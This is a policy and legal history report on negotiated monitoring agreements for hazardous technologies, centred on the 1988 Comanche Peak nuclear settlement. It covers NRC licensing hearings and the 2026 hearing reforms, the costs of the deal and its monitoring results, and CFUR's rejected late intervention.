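# Negotiated monitoring agreements as an alternative to licensing hearings for hazardous technologies

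## What is a negotiated monitoring agreement, and what does it replace?

A negotiated monitoring agreement is a bargain over a hazardous facility or technology. One party, usually a citizens' group or a state government, gives up a hearing, a lawsuit or a formal objection. In return, the operator accepts continuing outside review. The operator may open its site and files to a monitor, pay for the monitor's experts, or give the monitor a seat on a safety committee. The monitor can be the former opponent, an expert committee, an auditor or a state agency.

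Much of the American experience with these agreements comes from nuclear power, because US law lets people who live near a planned reactor request a trial-like hearing before the government licenses it. The central case is the 1988 settlement at Comanche Peak, a two-reactor plant in Texas. The United States holds no comparable hearing for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), so anyone who wanted such an agreement with an AI developer would have to offer something other than giving up a hearing.

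Unlike an ordinary settlement, which tends to end the dealings between the two sides, a negotiated monitoring agreement starts a relationship that can last for years. The opponent gives up a single chance to stop or reshape the project in exchange for a weaker but longer-lasting power to inspect it. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the opponent would have gained from the hearing, which varies a lot from one step to the next.

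### How a contested licensing hearing works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. When somebody objects to a licence application and meets the requirements for a hearing, a panel called the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the dispute. Its judges include lawyers and technical experts.

The process begins when the company applies for a licence. NRC staff start a technical review, and the agency publishes a notice telling the public how to request a hearing. At Comanche Peak, the agency announced the operating licence application in May 1978 and the opportunity for a hearing in February 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1989). At this point an opponent has little to work from beyond the application, which includes the company's own safety analysis.

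The opponent then files a petition to intervene, which must show standing, meaning that the licence could harm the opponent's own interests. Groups usually show this through members who live near the plant. Three Texas groups filed on time in 1979, and the State of Texas took part under a separate provision for interested states. A petitioner that the board admits becomes an intervenor, a party that can obtain documents, present witnesses and appeal, unlike someone who only sends the agency a comment.

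A petitioner with standing also needs a contention, a specific objection of fact or law that the board accepts for decision. A general claim that reactors are dangerous will fail, but a claim that the company's inspectors skipped checks required by a named regulation might succeed if the petitioner can support it with facts or an expert's opinion. An intervenor can keep a hearing alive with a single contention that the company cannot dispose of. The Comanche Peak board admitted 25 contentions in June 1980 and added three questions of its own. By 1984 only one contention remained, on quality assurance and quality control, the checks by which a builder shows that it built what it designed. A second proceeding, over more time to finish building Unit 1, began in 1986, and the quality assurance contention was still open when the parties settled in July 1988.

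Discovery comes next. It is probably the most valuable step for many opponents, because it gives them documents that the company would never have published. In the formal hearings of the 1980s, an intervenor could demand documents, send written questions that the company had to answer under oath, and question its employees in depositions. After the NRC overhauled its procedures in 2004, most cases moved to a simpler process in which each party hands over a defined set of documents without being asked.

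Witnesses give sworn testimony, much of it in writing before the hearing. Under the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, as they stood in July 2026, people sign affidavits under penalty of perjury, and the agency's Secretary must keep the transcripts, video recordings and exhibits. In the older formal hearings, each side cross-examined the other's witnesses, while in the lighter process the judges ask most of the questions and the parties suggest questions to them. Both kinds of hearing leave a mostly public record that reporters, state officials and later litigants can use, whoever wins.

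The board then issues an initial decision. It can reject the contention, require changes, or refuse to authorise the licence. Refusals were rare, but operators had reason to take the possibility seriously. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois over quality assurance, and the company won its licence only after a further hearing. A party that loses can ask the Commission, the appointed body that heads the agency, to review the decision, and can then go to a federal court of appeals. In the 1980s a separate appeal board reviewed licensing board decisions before the Commission did.

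A contested hearing takes time, and opponents could use the delay to bargain. In an operating-licence case of the 1980s, the company could not run its plant at full power until the board had ruled on the admitted contentions. A utility with a nearly finished reactor paid interest on it every month the hearing went on. An intervenor could therefore have a strong bargaining position even if it expected to lose on the merits, and critics of contested hearings have long objected to this.

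### How a hearing ends by settlement

In section 2.338 of its rules, the NRC encourages parties to settle (eCFR, *Settlement of issues; alternative dispute resolution*). They can ask for a settlement judge, who runs the negotiations and may not discuss the merits of the case with anyone outside the negotiations. What a party says in the talks cannot be used in a later hearing unless the parties agree otherwise. The case does not automatically pause during the talks, so the opponent keeps its leverage if the operator refuses a deal, but a small group has to pay for litigation and negotiation at the same time.

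Parties who reach a deal file the agreement, a proposed consent order and a motion explaining why the board should accept them. In the agreement, the parties must waive all further steps before the board and all rights to challenge the order in court. The agreement must also state that the order has the same force as one issued after a full hearing.

Once the NRC has issued a notice of hearing, a settlement binds the parties in the proceeding only if the presiding officer (normally the licensing board) or the Commission approves it. Either can still order a ruling on particular issues if the public interest requires one. This review is the main protection for people outside the settlement, but it is loose because the regulation contains no test for comparing the promised monitoring with what a hearing might have found. The judges decide how closely to examine the settlement.

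Licensing cases in the 1980s settled under an earlier provision, section 2.759, which also encouraged fair and reasonable settlements but did not specify their form. A companion rule for enforcement cases already let the presiding officer order a ruling on issues in the public interest. At Comanche Peak, the parties filed a joint motion to dismiss, and the board granted it on 13 July 1988, twelve days after the settlement. This gave the board little time to examine a plan for years of monitoring, although it was already familiar with the dispute.

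A settlement removes the opponent from the case, but NRC staff still have to review the application against the licensing standards, inspect the plant, enforce the rules and look into safety complaints. The Commission made this point in a 1989 order refusing to admit Joseph Macktal, an individual who had tried to join the Comanche Peak case after it closed. It told him to bring his technical concerns to the staff, who would review them as a matter of normal practice, and pointed him to section 2.206, under which anyone can petition the agency to act against a licensee. The public does lose a proceeding in which someone other than the staff could question the company under oath and get a ruling from independent judges.

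That loss was larger at the operating-licence stage than it would have been earlier. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects. It has no such requirement for an ordinary operating licence, so when the last intervenor at Comanche Peak withdrew, no hearing remained.

### Who can enforce the promises

People easily confuse negotiated monitoring agreements with several other arrangements that put an outside reviewer inside a company. The arrangements differ most in who can act when the company stops cooperating.

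| Arrangement | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated monitoring agreement | The operator and an opponent or state | The parties, as a contract; the regulator as well, if an agency order contains the terms | A lawsuit, or agency penalties where an order exists |
| Consent decree | The parties to a lawsuit, with a judge's approval | Any party to the suit, before the same court | A court order to comply, or punishment for contempt |
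| Deferred prosecution agreement | A prosecutor and a company facing criminal charges | The prosecutor | The prosecutor goes ahead with the charges |
| Licence condition | The regulator | The regulator | Fines, orders, or suspension or loss of the licence |
| Voluntary audit | A company and an auditor of its choice | The company and the auditor, under their own contract | Usually nothing that an outsider can set in motion |

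The categories overlap because "negotiated monitoring agreement" describes an exchange, while the other names mostly describe legal instruments, and the same exchange can take more than one legal form. If a group drops a lawsuit in return for access to a plant and the judge enters the terms as an order, the agreement is also a consent decree. This puts the group in a much better position than a contract alone would, because it can return to a judge who already knows the case, and it does not have to prove how much money a cancelled site visit cost it, which would be hard.

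A licence condition carries a stronger sanction, since the regulator can shut the plant, but the former opponent gives up control over enforcement. If the operator locks the monitor out, the opponent can petition the NRC under section 2.206, but the agency may decline, and courts seldom overturn such refusals. A deferred prosecution agreement puts neighbours in a similar position. It often installs an independent monitor, but the prosecutor decides whether the company has breached the agreement, and the neighbours have no say. With a voluntary audit, the outsider gave up nothing and has no claim. The company can narrow the audit or end it when the contract allows, though this does some harm to its reputation.

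A well-advised opponent might therefore ask for two of these at once, such as a contract it can enforce itself and a licence condition the NRC can enforce. Whether the operator agrees depends on how much it fears the hearing, and operators now have less reason to fear one at the NRC.

### What the NRC's reforms change

Pressure for faster hearings goes back to at least 1998. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) cites a policy statement from that year that urged licensing boards to set schedules for deciding the issues before them. Recent deadlines are much stricter. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing, set a 25-month limit for a decision on a new reactor, and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 cut it to 18 months, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order also sets a one-year limit for certain other applications,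 according to the Commission's *Streamlining the NRC’s Contested Hearing Process*.

The agency started with mandatory hearings, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain licences even if no one objects. The Act does not prescribe their format, as Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), and the Commission had used them at the end of licensing to check the review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened the procedures from 15 May 2026. A policy statement then shifted the emphasis to early public participation. In the official notice, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), the agency promises the public a chance to give views "without the encumbrances of seeking a contested hearing".

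This may well bring in more people, but it gives them very little to bargain with. Someone who offers views early in the process, without the rights of a party, gets no disclosure from the operator and cannot appeal, so the operator has no reason to pay for that person's silence.

The change to contested hearings matters more. The NRC proposed it in March 2026, announced the final rule on 30 October and published it on 3 November. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes it as the most significant revision of the agency's hearing procedures since 2004. The rule sorts cases into three tracks:

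- Standard, for the most complex applications, such as a commercial reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved.
- Focused, for most licence renewals and amendments, and for reactors that follow an earlier design.
- Expedited, for the simplest requests, such as certain small increases in a reactor's power.

The NRC expects standard and focused hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months and expedited ones less than six. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives longer hearing limits, 18 months for standard cases and 12 for focused ones. But the law-firm account gives 18 and 12 months as the usual schedules for the applications themselves, so the NRC's shorter figures are probably the better guide to the hearings.

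Hearings will also start earlier. They used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains. Now they will begin as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, and will run alongside the review. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said on a media call that he expects hearings to finish no later than the staff's review, as The Vanguard USA reported, which would mean that they no longer delay a licence.

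The licensing standards and the basic test for admitting a contention are unchanged, although petitioners must now name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether the application handles the matter badly or leaves it out. After public comments, the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small citizens' groups most. Disputes over the transfer of a licence from one company to another fall outside the three tracks and now go to a licensing board instead of the Commission itself.

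However, the rule reduces disclosure. The NRC staff will no longer assemble a hearing file, and the rule codifies the common practice of letting parties withhold nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. Each proceeding also gets a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", after which an intervenor with a new issue must meet the stricter standards for reopening a closed record.

The rule covers proceedings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026, so no full hearing has yet taken place under it. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) called the proposed version a meaningful improvement and said the results would depend on implementation. Boards may miss their deadlines, as they have before.

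If the new hearing deadlines hold, an opponent has much less to bargain with. The Comanche Peak case ran for more than nine years between the notice of opportunity for a hearing and the settlement, so the company had good reason to want it over. An operator facing a one-year hearing that runs in parallel with the staff's review can wait it out. The opponent can still offer to spare the company the disclosure of embarrassing documents or the risk of an adverse ruling, but it has fewer documents to work with and less time to prepare its experts. The reform also makes late discoveries harder to litigate. Construction defects often turn up late, and a permanent monitor is most useful for catching those defects, so the reform makes monitoring more attractive to an opponent while weakening its leverage to get it. Under the new schedule, the best time to ask for a monitor is probably the first few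 weeks after the board admits a contention, before the evidence is in and while the operator is still unsure how the judges will rule.

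## What was exchanged at Comanche Peak, and what did the monitoring achieve?

The Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), the group that settled at Comanche Peak, began in Dallas in January 1974 with six founders and no engineering expertise. Its president, Juanita Ellis, was a former church secretary who worked at her husband's plant nursery, according to a 1990 profile in Texas Monthly. Texas Utilities Electric (TU Electric), the company building the plant, expected to have two reactors running by 1980 for $779 million. It started the first one in April 1990, and by then the project had cost more than $11 billion.

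CASE opposed the licence for most of that time. From July 1988 it worked inside the plant as a paid monitor, with a vote on a safety committee and the right to take its complaints to the NRC.

### How one group came to hold the only objection

Besides CASE, the original intervenors were ACORN, a public-interest organisation, and Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation (CFUR), formed by Fort Worth volunteers who had broken away from CASE. The hearings opened in December 1981. According to CASE (1993), in a filing to the NRC's commissioners, both groups had withdrawn by early 1982, ACORN because it had run out of money. CASE was then the only opponent TU Electric had to defeat or satisfy.

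Ellis quit her job at an insurance company in the spring of 1982 to work on the hearings. That summer Mark Walsh called her. He was an engineer who had just quit Comanche Peak because his bosses would not listen to him about pipe supports, the metal braces that hold piping in place, including the pipes that carry cooling water to and from the reactor core. Walsh thought many of the supports might not withstand stress. A second former engineer, Jack Doyle, supplied stacks of documents on the poor designs. Other witnesses testified that some supports were missing and that workers had installed others backward. Some supports could slide along the pipe or rotate around it, and in a few places the pipe was holding up the support. If a support fails, the pipe can break, and if cooling water stops reaching the core, the fuel can overheat and melt.

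In December 1983 the board told TU Electric that it would get no operating licence until it could show that the plant was safe. William Counsil, the company's vice chairman, described the ruling more mildly in NRC's *Briefing on Status of Comanche Peak* (1989), a transcript of a meeting with the commissioners, as a decision that effectively required a plan for dealing with the intervenors' concerns. The ruling kept TU Electric from running Unit 1, which it had essentially finished building and testing by late 1984.

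The NRC sent its own review team in July 1984, and the team spent 20,000 inspector-hours on the plant in ten weeks. The company's reinspection programme kept finding problems, and in January 1985 the company asked the board to suspend the hearings while it worked out how extensive they were. The company then re-engineered the plant. Three engineering firms checked the safety-related design and compared the installed hardware with it. A separate outside team spent four years reviewing the plant and the repairs. The company also forced out four senior executives, changed its law firm and replaced its original architect-engineer.

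The contested hearing and the NRC's inspections had forced the largest repairs to the plant before anyone discussed a settlement, and nothing CASE did later as a monitor changed the plant as much.

### Two years of private talks

Counsil joined TU Electric in 1985 to run its nuclear business. In June 1986 he phoned Ellis and suggested that they get to know each other before the hearings resumed. They talked for three hours at a fried-chicken restaurant. Counsil admitted that the plant had problems, and he learned that Ellis wanted a safe plant and did not object to nuclear power as such. In July he handed her three boxes of company documents in a parking lot. By November he was asking what it would take to settle.

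Ellis kept the talks secret from her allies. She went on collecting affidavits from workers, and in 1987 CASE's newsletter still argued that the plant should never get a licence. News of the talks would have weakened her threat to keep litigating, but keeping them secret meant that CASE's supporters had no say in the terms.

Discovery against CASE opened on 28 April 1988 under the board's schedule, according to a TU Electric progress report (1988). CASE, which had very little money, now had to answer the company's demands for information as well as pursue its own. The next day Counsil met Ellis and her husband at the Dallas Public Library. He asked them to sign a confidentiality statement, then gave them a letter acknowledging "deficiencies" in the plant's design and construction, admitting that the company had lacked nuclear expertise, and crediting CASE with making the plant safer.

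The letter was part of what CASE got, but it turned out to be less valuable than it looked. Counsil read it into the public record that July, but in later hearings over electricity rates he testified that by "deficiencies" he had meant open items arising from changes in NRC rules. He would have found it much harder to explain away a licensing board's finding.

On 1 June the parties appeared before the board to discuss the hearing schedule. According to the transcript (NRC, 1988), TU Electric's lawyer, George Edgar, announced on behalf of everyone that the pipe-support issues were closed except for implementation. He said the remaining question was "did you do what you said you were going to do". Ellis told the judges that Doyle was, for the most part, well pleased with what he had seen of the repairs. Edgar also listed some broader subjects for the hearing, including root causes and the harassment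 of workers.

The deal then came together quickly:

- 23–25 June: CASE and the company scheduled open meetings on the repairs and a tour of the plant, according to a notice from TU Electric (1988).
- 28 June: CASE and TU Electric signed the settlement agreement, which ran to 81 pages with its exhibits.
- 30 June: CASE, TU Electric and the NRC staff signed a 26-page Joint Stipulation, which made the regulator's staff a party to the monitoring.
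- 1 July: the parties announced the deal and filed the stipulation with a joint motion to dismiss.
- 5 July: the board ordered an end to the proceedings, subject to a condition.
- 13 July: the board dismissed both cases in an order known as LBP-88-18B and attached the two agreements, which took effect that day.

The page counts and most of the dates come from a list of documents in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1989). Texas Monthly dates the signing to 13 July, probably because the agreements took effect that day.

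The board dismissed the cases after concluding that it knew of no remaining matters in controversy, according to a later filing in the NRC docket. But six weeks earlier, Edgar had named root causes and harassment as subjects for the hearing. No judge ever ruled on those subjects in the licensing case, because the only party that could pursue them had settled.

### What CASE could do under the agreement

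CASE later described the deal as "an exchange of one process" for another. As a monitor it could do the following:

- **Vote on safety recommendations.** CASE held a seat on the Operations Review Committee, a nine-member body that oversaw safety at the plant and made recommendations to management.
- **Enter the site** on 48 hours' notice.
- **Take part in inspections and ask for audits,** using its own consultants.
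- **Attend meetings** between TU Electric and the NRC.
- **Escalate disagreements.** If CASE and the company could not agree, CASE could take the dispute to the NRC staff. Under paragraph B.3 of the stipulation, the director of the NRC's Comanche Peak project division had to act on such disputes, and in September 1988 two NRC offices adopted a five-page protocol for resolving them.
- **Speak freely.** Ellis could talk to the press at any time about anything she liked, and CASE expressly kept its right to bring any safety concern to the NRC.

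TU Electric could not fire CASE the way it could fire a contractor. This was probably the most valuable protection on the list after the freedom to speak, since a consultant who needs a contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the company.

The vote gave CASE little power. It was one of nine on a committee that could only advise, so CASE could lose every time and could not have stopped work even if it had won. A seat does bring documents and advance notice that an outsider would have to fight for. Accounts differ slightly on who held it. Texas Observer's *Critical Compromise* (1989) reported that both Ellis and CASE's lawyer, Billie Garde, would sit on the committee. NRC staff's *Summary of Meeting on September 22, 1988* (1988) described an appointment for Ellis "or her designated alternate", so Garde was most likely the alternate.

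The same meeting dealt with a more unusual request, which TU Electric had made on 5 August 1988, for the NRC to write CASE's seat into the plant's technical specifications (*Proposed Changes to the NRC Second Draft Technical Specifications*, 1988). These are operating rules that form part of a reactor's licence, so the company could not remove a monitor named in them without asking the NRC to change the licence.

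The arrangement ran for five years or until one year after the second reactor began commercial operation. In practice, the five-year limit applied. CASE expected its rights under the stipulation to end on 13 July 1993, and in March of that year the commissioners were still considering whether to let Unit 2 run at full power. Almost two years of the term had passed before Unit 1 got a full-power licence, and only a few months remained when Unit 2 was ready to run. CASE had the most access while the company was completing repairs and running tests, when an extra inspector could do the most good, but it had no role in the decades of operation that followed.

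### What the deal cost, and what delay would have cost

TU Electric paid about $10 million. Of this, $4.5 million reimbursed CASE for its expenses over almost a decade, and $5.5 million went to whistleblowers, most of whom had claims pending against the company. TU Electric also agreed to pay CASE $150,000 a year for five years to fund the monitoring, which brings the total to $10.75 million.

CASE had more money available than the annual payment. Citing a short financial statement that CASE issued a year after the settlement, Texas Monthly reported that Ellis had received $175,750 for past work and that she and her husband had received $35,100 for expenses. The rest, roughly $4.3 million, went to the monitoring. If CASE spent all of it over the five years, it had about $1 million a year including the annual payment, nearly seven times the payment alone. By 1990 CASE had seven full-time and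 part-time staff, including the Ellises, and also hired outside consultants.

Against this stood the cost of an idle plant. Each year of delay cost the company roughly $1 billion in expenses and interest. The magazine did not show how anyone calculated the figure, but it is believable. In a report from November 1988 the journalist Jeff Posey put the cost of the plant at $9.1 billion, and $1 billion is about 11 percent of that, a plausible yearly charge on money tied up at the interest rates of the 1980s. The arithmetic is then simple:

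- $1 billion ÷ 365 days ≈ $2.74 million a day
- $10 million ÷ $2.74 million a day ≈ 3.65 days
- $1 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $1,900 a minute
- $150,000 ÷ $1,900 a minute ≈ 79 minutes

The main payments equalled the cost of less than four days of delay, and a year of funding for the monitor equalled the cost of about an hour and twenty minutes of delay.

These figures overstate how good the deal was for the company, because a hearing does not delay a plant that is still unfinished. CASE wrote that the reinspection and redesign took almost nineteen months more after the dismissal, which brings the date to early 1990. A hearing that ended before then would have cost TU Electric little beyond its legal fees. The deal protected the company against a hearing that dragged on after the plant was ready. Even if the company saw only a 1 percent chance that the hearing would hold up a finished plant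 for a year, the expected cost was 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. Given how long the case had already lasted, a careful executive would surely have put the chance higher.

CASE could probably have asked for more. Paying $150,000 a year for the whole of a 40-year operating licence would have cost the company $6 million, as much as a little over two days of delay. The price was therefore not a serious obstacle to a longer term, though management might have objected to a permanent monitor for other reasons.

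### Why CASE thought its own case was weak

Ellis settled partly because her chronic backache was getting worse and CASE was running out of money. Since 1984 CASE had relied on lawyers from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington firm that represents whistleblowers, and the firm was threatening to withdraw for lack of funds. Ellis said her main reason was that CASE had run out of issues. About a month before the settlement, Walsh and Doyle had reviewed the company's plans for new pipe supports and found them acceptable, which left CASE without its best witnesses on its strongest issue.

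The transcript of 1 June confirms her account of the pipe supports. Counsil gave the commissioners a similar account in 1989, saying that CASE did not fundamentally disagree with how the company was checking and correcting the plant, and mainly wanted to be sure that the company would do the work as described.

If that was the real dispute by 1988, monitoring suited it fairly well. A licensing board could have ruled on whether the repair programme was sound, perhaps with evidence from a sample of finished work, but it could not have watched the workers for the next nineteen months. CASE also argued that it could study some problems in more depth as a monitor than in a hearing. That argument does not apply to the questions about root causes and harassment, which concerned how the company had behaved, because sworn testimony and cross-examination are better than site visits for examining past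 conduct.

CASE seems to have bargained as a party with a weak case would, even though TU Electric had more reason to worry about the schedule. The company's willingness to pay does not show that CASE had misjudged the merits.

### What the monitors pursued

One early dispute was over the cold hydrostatic test, in which workers fill the reactor's cooling system with water and raise the pressure to check that it holds. CASE wanted a full cold test at a higher pressure than the standard hot-water test, because Ellis thought this would better imitate an emergency. TU Electric refused, but it ran a modified cold test in addition to the normal hot one, with higher temperatures but less pressure than she had recommended. Ellis told the Texas Observer (1989) that she was "reasonably sure" the modified test was at least partly a response to CASE's request.

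In August 1989 the NRC staff sided with the company, concluding that the required cold test had been acceptable and that the records supported it. The NRC (1990) repeated this position in a letter to Ellis the following February. CASE therefore obtained half of what it wanted even though the staff saw no need for the company to do anything. A monitor can sometimes get such a concession by asking, while a party to a hearing usually has to show that the company broke a rule.

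A much longer dispute began in November 1987, when a worker raised concerns about scaling calculations, which convert a physical quantity such as pressure into the electrical signal that an instrument sends. If the conversion is wrong, operators and automatic safety systems can act on a false reading. The worker settled a complaint against the company that was pending at the US Department of Labor, but he did not think anyone had fixed the problem.

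CASE hired a consultant, Owen Thero, to work with him. At CASE's urging, the company set up a special audit and let both men take part. CASE then spent more than a year on a four-volume report of 445 pages, with 1,742 pages of attachments, and sent it to the NRC in July 1990. In it, CASE argued that the company had no adequate programme for reviewing the calculations and their paperwork. The matter took over three years to resolve.

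NRC staff did their own audit and found discrepancies in the calculations, but concluded that the errors would not stop the instruments from doing their job, because the company also calibrated and tested them. They left open the question of how the company had prepared the calculations and handled earlier audit findings. Speaking for CASE in March 1993, Thero told the commissioners that an NRC inspection team had recognised the scaling programme as a strength in late 1991, after the company made corrections. He also acknowledged that both the staff and TU Electric had thought the issue less important than CASE did. CASE can fairly claim credit for a better programme, but its claim to have prevented an accident is much weaker, given what the staff concluded about the original errors.

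The clearest result came from a dispute over a quality-control inspector's dismissal. In November 1989 the inspector, who was checking deliveries of a material called Therm-A-Lag, lost the job on the day of an argument over how to document a defect. CASE alleged intimidation. NRC staff investigated and reported two apparent violations at the end of January 1990: the company had failed to follow its own procedures for recording the defect, and its inadequate corrective action had led inspectors to believe that they would lose their jobs if they raised safety concerns. The staff could not establish that the dismissal was retaliation, and they found that no faulty material had gone into the plant. The NRC later proposed a $25,000 fine.

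Here the NRC confirmed the core of a complaint that CASE had pursued. The complaint mattered because frightened inspectors report fewer problems. The NRC might have learned of the incident without CASE, since it had staff at the plant and took complaints directly from workers, but it investigated the incident as part of a dispute involving CASE. The fine was small, equal to the company's losses from about thirteen minutes of delay.

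Doyle, the former pipe-support witness, also reviewed how TU Electric had handled coating problems in the station service water system, which supplies cooling water to safety equipment. The staff called his assessment "comprehensive and enlightening" and agreed that the company's evaluations of its own deficiencies sometimes lacked depth. The staff's own inspections had already led them to much the same view, so his review mainly strengthened an existing finding. On most of CASE's other topics, which included Teflon tape, suspect bolts and wire insulation, the staff found nothing that the company had to resolve before it received a licence.

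Part of CASE's work was passing on concerns from workers who were afraid to give the NRC their names. Some documents also reached it anonymously in the post. The effect of this work is hard to measure, but it may have mattered as much as the formal disputes, because workers had first exposed the problems with the pipe supports.

### The refusal of February 1990

The agreement faced a harder test when the NRC was about to license Unit 1. On 10 January 1990 Garde asked that, before issuing a low-power licence, the agency make sure TU Electric had a working programme for finding the root causes of its problems. This was close to one of the subjects that had dropped out of the hearing in 1988. Thomas Murley, director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, met CASE at the plant on 29 January and questioned the company during the same visit. On 2 February the company wrote to him about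 how it would improve its evaluations.

CASE still wanted a delay, and on 6 February it sent the commissioners an ordinary section 2.206 petition. Ellis wrote that the plant appeared to be in better condition than before, but that its managers still could not admit that problems existed.

The NRC refused the petition and issued the licence on the same day, 8 February, two days after the petition. Murley's letter of refusal to Ellis and the NRC's *Issuance of Facility Operating License No. NPF-28 for Comanche Peak* (1990) both carry that date. Texas Monthly reported instead that the NRC rejected the petition the day after receiving it and issued the licence two days later. The staff had already told the parties that they would not issue the licence before 9 a.m. on 8 February, as the NRC (1990) noted in an order on another group's request for a stay.

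Murley accepted much of CASE's criticism. He wrote that its complaints had a common element of weakness in how TU Electric evaluated and resolved deficiencies. However, he found that the company's procedures met the NRC's rules overall, that it was correcting any effects on safety, and that no outstanding matter justified withholding a licence to load fuel and run at up to 5 percent power. The staff would deal with later failures through ordinary enforcement.

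CASE had persuaded the regulator that the weakness existed but still could not delay the licence. Six years earlier, a licensing board with doubts about the plant could keep a nearly finished reactor idle, but under the 1988 arrangement the NRC had the final say on disputes. The commissioners passed CASE's petition to the staff, who were about to issue the licence and had signed the stipulation with CASE, so nobody independent of the licensing decision reviewed the petition.

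The scaling dispute was also still open. Ellis asked for another postponement that April and told the NRC that she could not say the plant was safe. The agency then issued the full-power licence on 17 April (*Issuance of Facility Operating License No. NPF-87 for Comanche Peak*, 1990).

The monitoring still had some value. Murley's visit, his questions and the company's promised improvements came after CASE's letter of 10 January, although an NRC inspection team had raised similar concerns that the company would have had to answer anyway. The episode shows that CASE could get problems investigated, and often corrected, but only as long as it did not ask the company or the NRC to wait.

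### Whose judgement of success to trust

CASE told the commissioners in 1993 that it had achieved more than it expected and that Comanche Peak was much safer than it would otherwise have been. It was defending itself against charges that it had sold its silence, so it had a strong reason to present its work favorably. But it also said that it could only ever examine samples, in a hearing or outside one, and that it expected some issues to be open when its term ended. One issue still under discussion was radiological work control, the system that limits workers' exposure to radiation.

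The NRC staff also judged the settlement a success. In a January 1990 letter to CFUR, which CASE attached to its 1993 filing, they wrote that CASE had actively taken part in monitoring and that the settlement had led to the continuing resolution of safety issues that CASE presented. This is better evidence than CASE's own word, since the staff often disagreed with CASE. But the staff were a party to the arrangement and were answering a complaint about it. They also claimed less than CASE did, because they described issues being resolved without saying how much safer the plant became.

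No one can determine how much difference CASE's monitoring made without knowing what would have happened if CASE had withdrawn, because many others were looking for the same faults. By 1988 TU Electric had new managers and large teams of outside engineers, and the NRC had a project division devoted solely to the plant. Any of them might have found what CASE found, perhaps later.

Comparing Comanche Peak with other reactors of the same age would help only a little. It had gone through far more reinspection than most plants, so a good safety record afterwards could be due to the reinspection rather than the monitoring. A bad record would be just as hard to interpret, because an active monitor tends to increase the number of recorded violations, as CASE did with the quality-control inspector, and this can make the plant with the better monitor look worse. Texas Monthly reported four unexpected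 shutdowns in the months after the April 1990 start-up, none of them serious, but new reactors often have such trouble whether or not anyone is monitoring them.

It is also unknown what the hearing that CASE gave up would have achieved. It might have added very little, since CASE's engineers were satisfied with the pipe supports and CASE was nearly out of money. Or sworn testimony on root causes might have exposed the weak evaluations that Murley described in 1990 while the board could still withhold the licence. The most practical evidence would be a dated history of each problem, showing who raised it first, whether the company or the NRC already knew, and what physically changed as a result. The surviving documents supply much of that history for the scaling calculations and the dismissed inspector, but not for the plant as a whole, so CASE's claim that it made Comanche Peak much safer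 is plausible but unproven.

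## What do the public and other opponents lose when one party settles?

CASE's withdrawal ended the licensing hearing for everyone, including people who had relied on CASE to speak for them. Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation (CFUR), the Fort Worth group, had left the case in 1982, when the Texas groups were short of money and competing for the same donors. CFUR explained in its *Request for Hearing and Petition for Leave to Intervene* (1988) that the intervenors had agreed to let CASE carry on alone. Nine of CFUR's original contentions stayed in the case. The last one open in 1988, on quality assurance, belonged jointly to all three groups. CFUR's members kept giving CASE money and research, and drove, fed and housed its witnesses and lawyers.

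Around June 1988, when CASE dropped its objection to the new pipe-support design, CFUR asked CASE whether it meant to continue the case. CASE replied that it did not intend to withdraw and that many serious safety issues remained. Ellis had by then been in private talks with TU Electric for two years, and she signed the settlement within weeks.

### Why CFUR could not take over the case

CFUR had one chance to rejoin the case before it closed. It filed a petition around the time of the last prehearing conference but then withdrew it. The licensing board left CFUR free to file again and listed points a new petition should address, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in the dispute that followed, *Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Johnson, 1990).

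CFUR filed again on 11 August 1988, 29 days after the dismissal. It offered a former plant engineer, identified only as John Doe, who alleged that the company had falsified engineering calculations and knew of perjury in the hearing record. According to CFUR, he had refused a large settlement because it would have stopped him from going before the board. CFUR also cited recent NRC inspection reports, including findings on the 1982 cold hydrostatic test, which the NRC staff later accepted.

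The NRC's rules at the time let it admit a latecomer after weighing five factors, one of which was whether the petitioner had good cause for being late. The petitioner had to show that the factors, on balance, favoured admission. Without good cause, it needed a compelling case on the other four. The commissioners decided CFUR's petition themselves and refused it on 21 December 1988 in order CLI-88-12.

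| Factor | CFUR's argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause for filing late | It had relied on CASE, and nobody could have foreseen the settlement | Against CFUR |
| Other ways to protect its interest | Nothing else would let it present evidence and cross-examine witnesses | For CFUR |
| Ability to help develop a sound record | It had witnesses, inspection reports and years of work on the case | Against CFUR |
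| Representation by existing parties | No intervenor remained | For CFUR |
| Broadening the issues or causing delay | It would take the case as it stood, after 30 to 60 days of preparation | Against CFUR |

The two factors in CFUR's favour carry less weight under NRC precedent, so the ruling on good cause largely decided the outcome. The Commission held that a group relying on another intervenor takes the risk that the intervenor will stop representing it. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal on 12 April 1990. Judge Johnson accepted that the settlement had surprised CFUR but called the group "a legal stranger to the action". The court asked only whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily, and courts are especially reluctant to find that an agency has done so when it is applying its own rules. According to the NRC, the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 9 October 1990.

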